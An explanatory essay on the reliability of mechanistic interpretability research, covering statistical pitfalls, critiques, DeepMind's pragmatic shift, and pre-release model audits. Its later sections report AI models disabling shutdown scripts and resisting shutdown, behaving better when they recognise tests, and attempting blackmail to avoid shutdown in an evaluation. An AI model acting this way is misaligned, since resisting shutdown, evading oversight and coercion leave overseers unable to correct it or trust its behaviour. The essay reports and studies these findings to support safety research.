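Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the quarter or so of prompts on which their graphs worked. An existence proof can still be valid when its cases are selected this way. But selection can also happen within a single case, because a researcher who considers enough possible explanations will probably find one that seems to fit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The mistake was to test many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated measurements will look significant by chance.

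The paper reproduces this mistake with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. Some of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for multiple tests removes this result but leaves other spurious findings in place. The paper therefore recommends repeating each analysis on a randomised network. If the explanation looks equally good there, it probably doesn't reflect anything the network learned. This control works well for feature labels, but it would be little help in judging the Dallas swap, because a random network can't name Austin.

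A successful intervention doesn't rule out other explanations either. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment in which changing the direction that seemed to carry a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a perpendicular direction. They want researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. One assumption behind swaps is that the change does not activate a route the model normally leaves unused. This is a particular concern for the Dallas swaps that needed very strong activations.

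Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. By their criteria, none included a falsifiability test, and five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, as enough to support a causal claim. The papers were not a random sample, and only one person classified them. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details. They again found no dedicated sections, but often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. The audits are fairly good evidence that researchers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but weaker evidence about the quality of their experiments.

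*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests that laboratories report every claim in a common format, as a set of nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes that software can recheck. The proposal would also require tests on unfamiliar inputs. Circuit claims would fit this format well, but an early hypothesis might have no measured outcomes.

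### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors were parts of general-purpose components such as adders, but a naive researcher might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it.

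A "Texas" feature could mislead researchers in the same way if it did a more general job that the Dallas prompt happened to require. Researchers can guard against this by testing a part in unrelated contexts, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they found an addition feature active in a journal citation. Jonas and Kording thought their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to doing so, for instance by comparing prompts that differ only in the name of a city.

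Jonas and Kording also discuss standards for understanding part of a system. One is to describe the part's inputs, outputs and workings so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. The hand-written curve detectors probably come closest to meeting this standard of all the findings about ordinary networks.

They recommended that neuroscientists first try their methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers have begun to do this. For example, they have tested transcoders on toy networks whose mechanisms are known, with mixed results.

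### Whether the work has paid off

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that more than a decade of this research has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network.
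- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts.
- DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified performed worse after a slight change to the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself may be unrealistic. A large model's weights take up terabytes, but people need an explanation short enough to grasp. Any explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

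The failures they list are real, but other researchers found most of them by testing earlier claims, which is how a field should correct itself. The list also omits the Haiku study, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. Their argument about length works against attempts to explain a whole model, but less well against explanations of a single answer. Their point about unusual cases is harder to dismiss, because a method that works on a quarter of prompts may well fail on the ones that matter most.

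### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a less drastic conclusion. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious projects, including its own. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then chooses a proxy task, which it can use to measure progress on today's models.

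Their experience with sparse autoencoders influenced this decision. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged progress largely by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct activations, but they did not know how much accuracy they needed. They learned more from testing their prediction that classifiers built from sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, even though the prediction mostly failed. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better with a dataset designed to study it.

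The team has kept much of the biological approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. The team still wants more "model biology", meaning the study of what drives a model's behaviour. Researchers could use this to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused.

In one such case, the team did not need to look inside the model. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and once the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so this explanation may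 not apply to other models.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. It argues that interpretability methods need a lot of resources and have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so only work that scores well will survive. A commenter on the team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should do purely curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how many. Another commenter supported the team by citing Kuhn, who thought paradigms win acceptance by solving problems that a field considers urgent.

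Jack Lindsey, who led the Haiku study, told the team that he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not very helpful while he is still exploring. So he and the Google DeepMind researchers agree that findings should be tested objectively, and disagree mainly about when to test them.

### Audits before release

Developers also use interpretability to check new models before release. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

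The Google DeepMind team considers this a model of pragmatic research, and notes that sparse autoencoders worked no better than simple steering. It also mentions another explanation, which it thinks is unlikely, that the direction included concepts related to misbehaviour and subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Opus 4.6 had sometimes answered in Russian for no obvious reason, and the descriptions helped the researchers trace this to badly formatted training data. They also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The rate of these signs was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model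 never mentioned a test. But the rate was also 4 per cent in ordinary conversations, so a rate just above 5 per cent is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

The Russian case is more convincing because the researchers could check the training data. They need such checks because the tool sometimes invents specific details. In a harder test, AI investigators using the tool worked out the cause of a planted fault without seeing the model's training data, while investigators using sparse autoencoders failed.

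Gurnee and colleagues also studied test recognition, using the Jacobian lens on a fictional scenario in which a Claude model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The word "fake" appeared in the readout before the model wrote anything. After the researchers removed 28 directions related to recognising a test, the model mentioned being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

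An audit that finds nothing is much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their methods found no problems, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there was a significant chance they had missed something.
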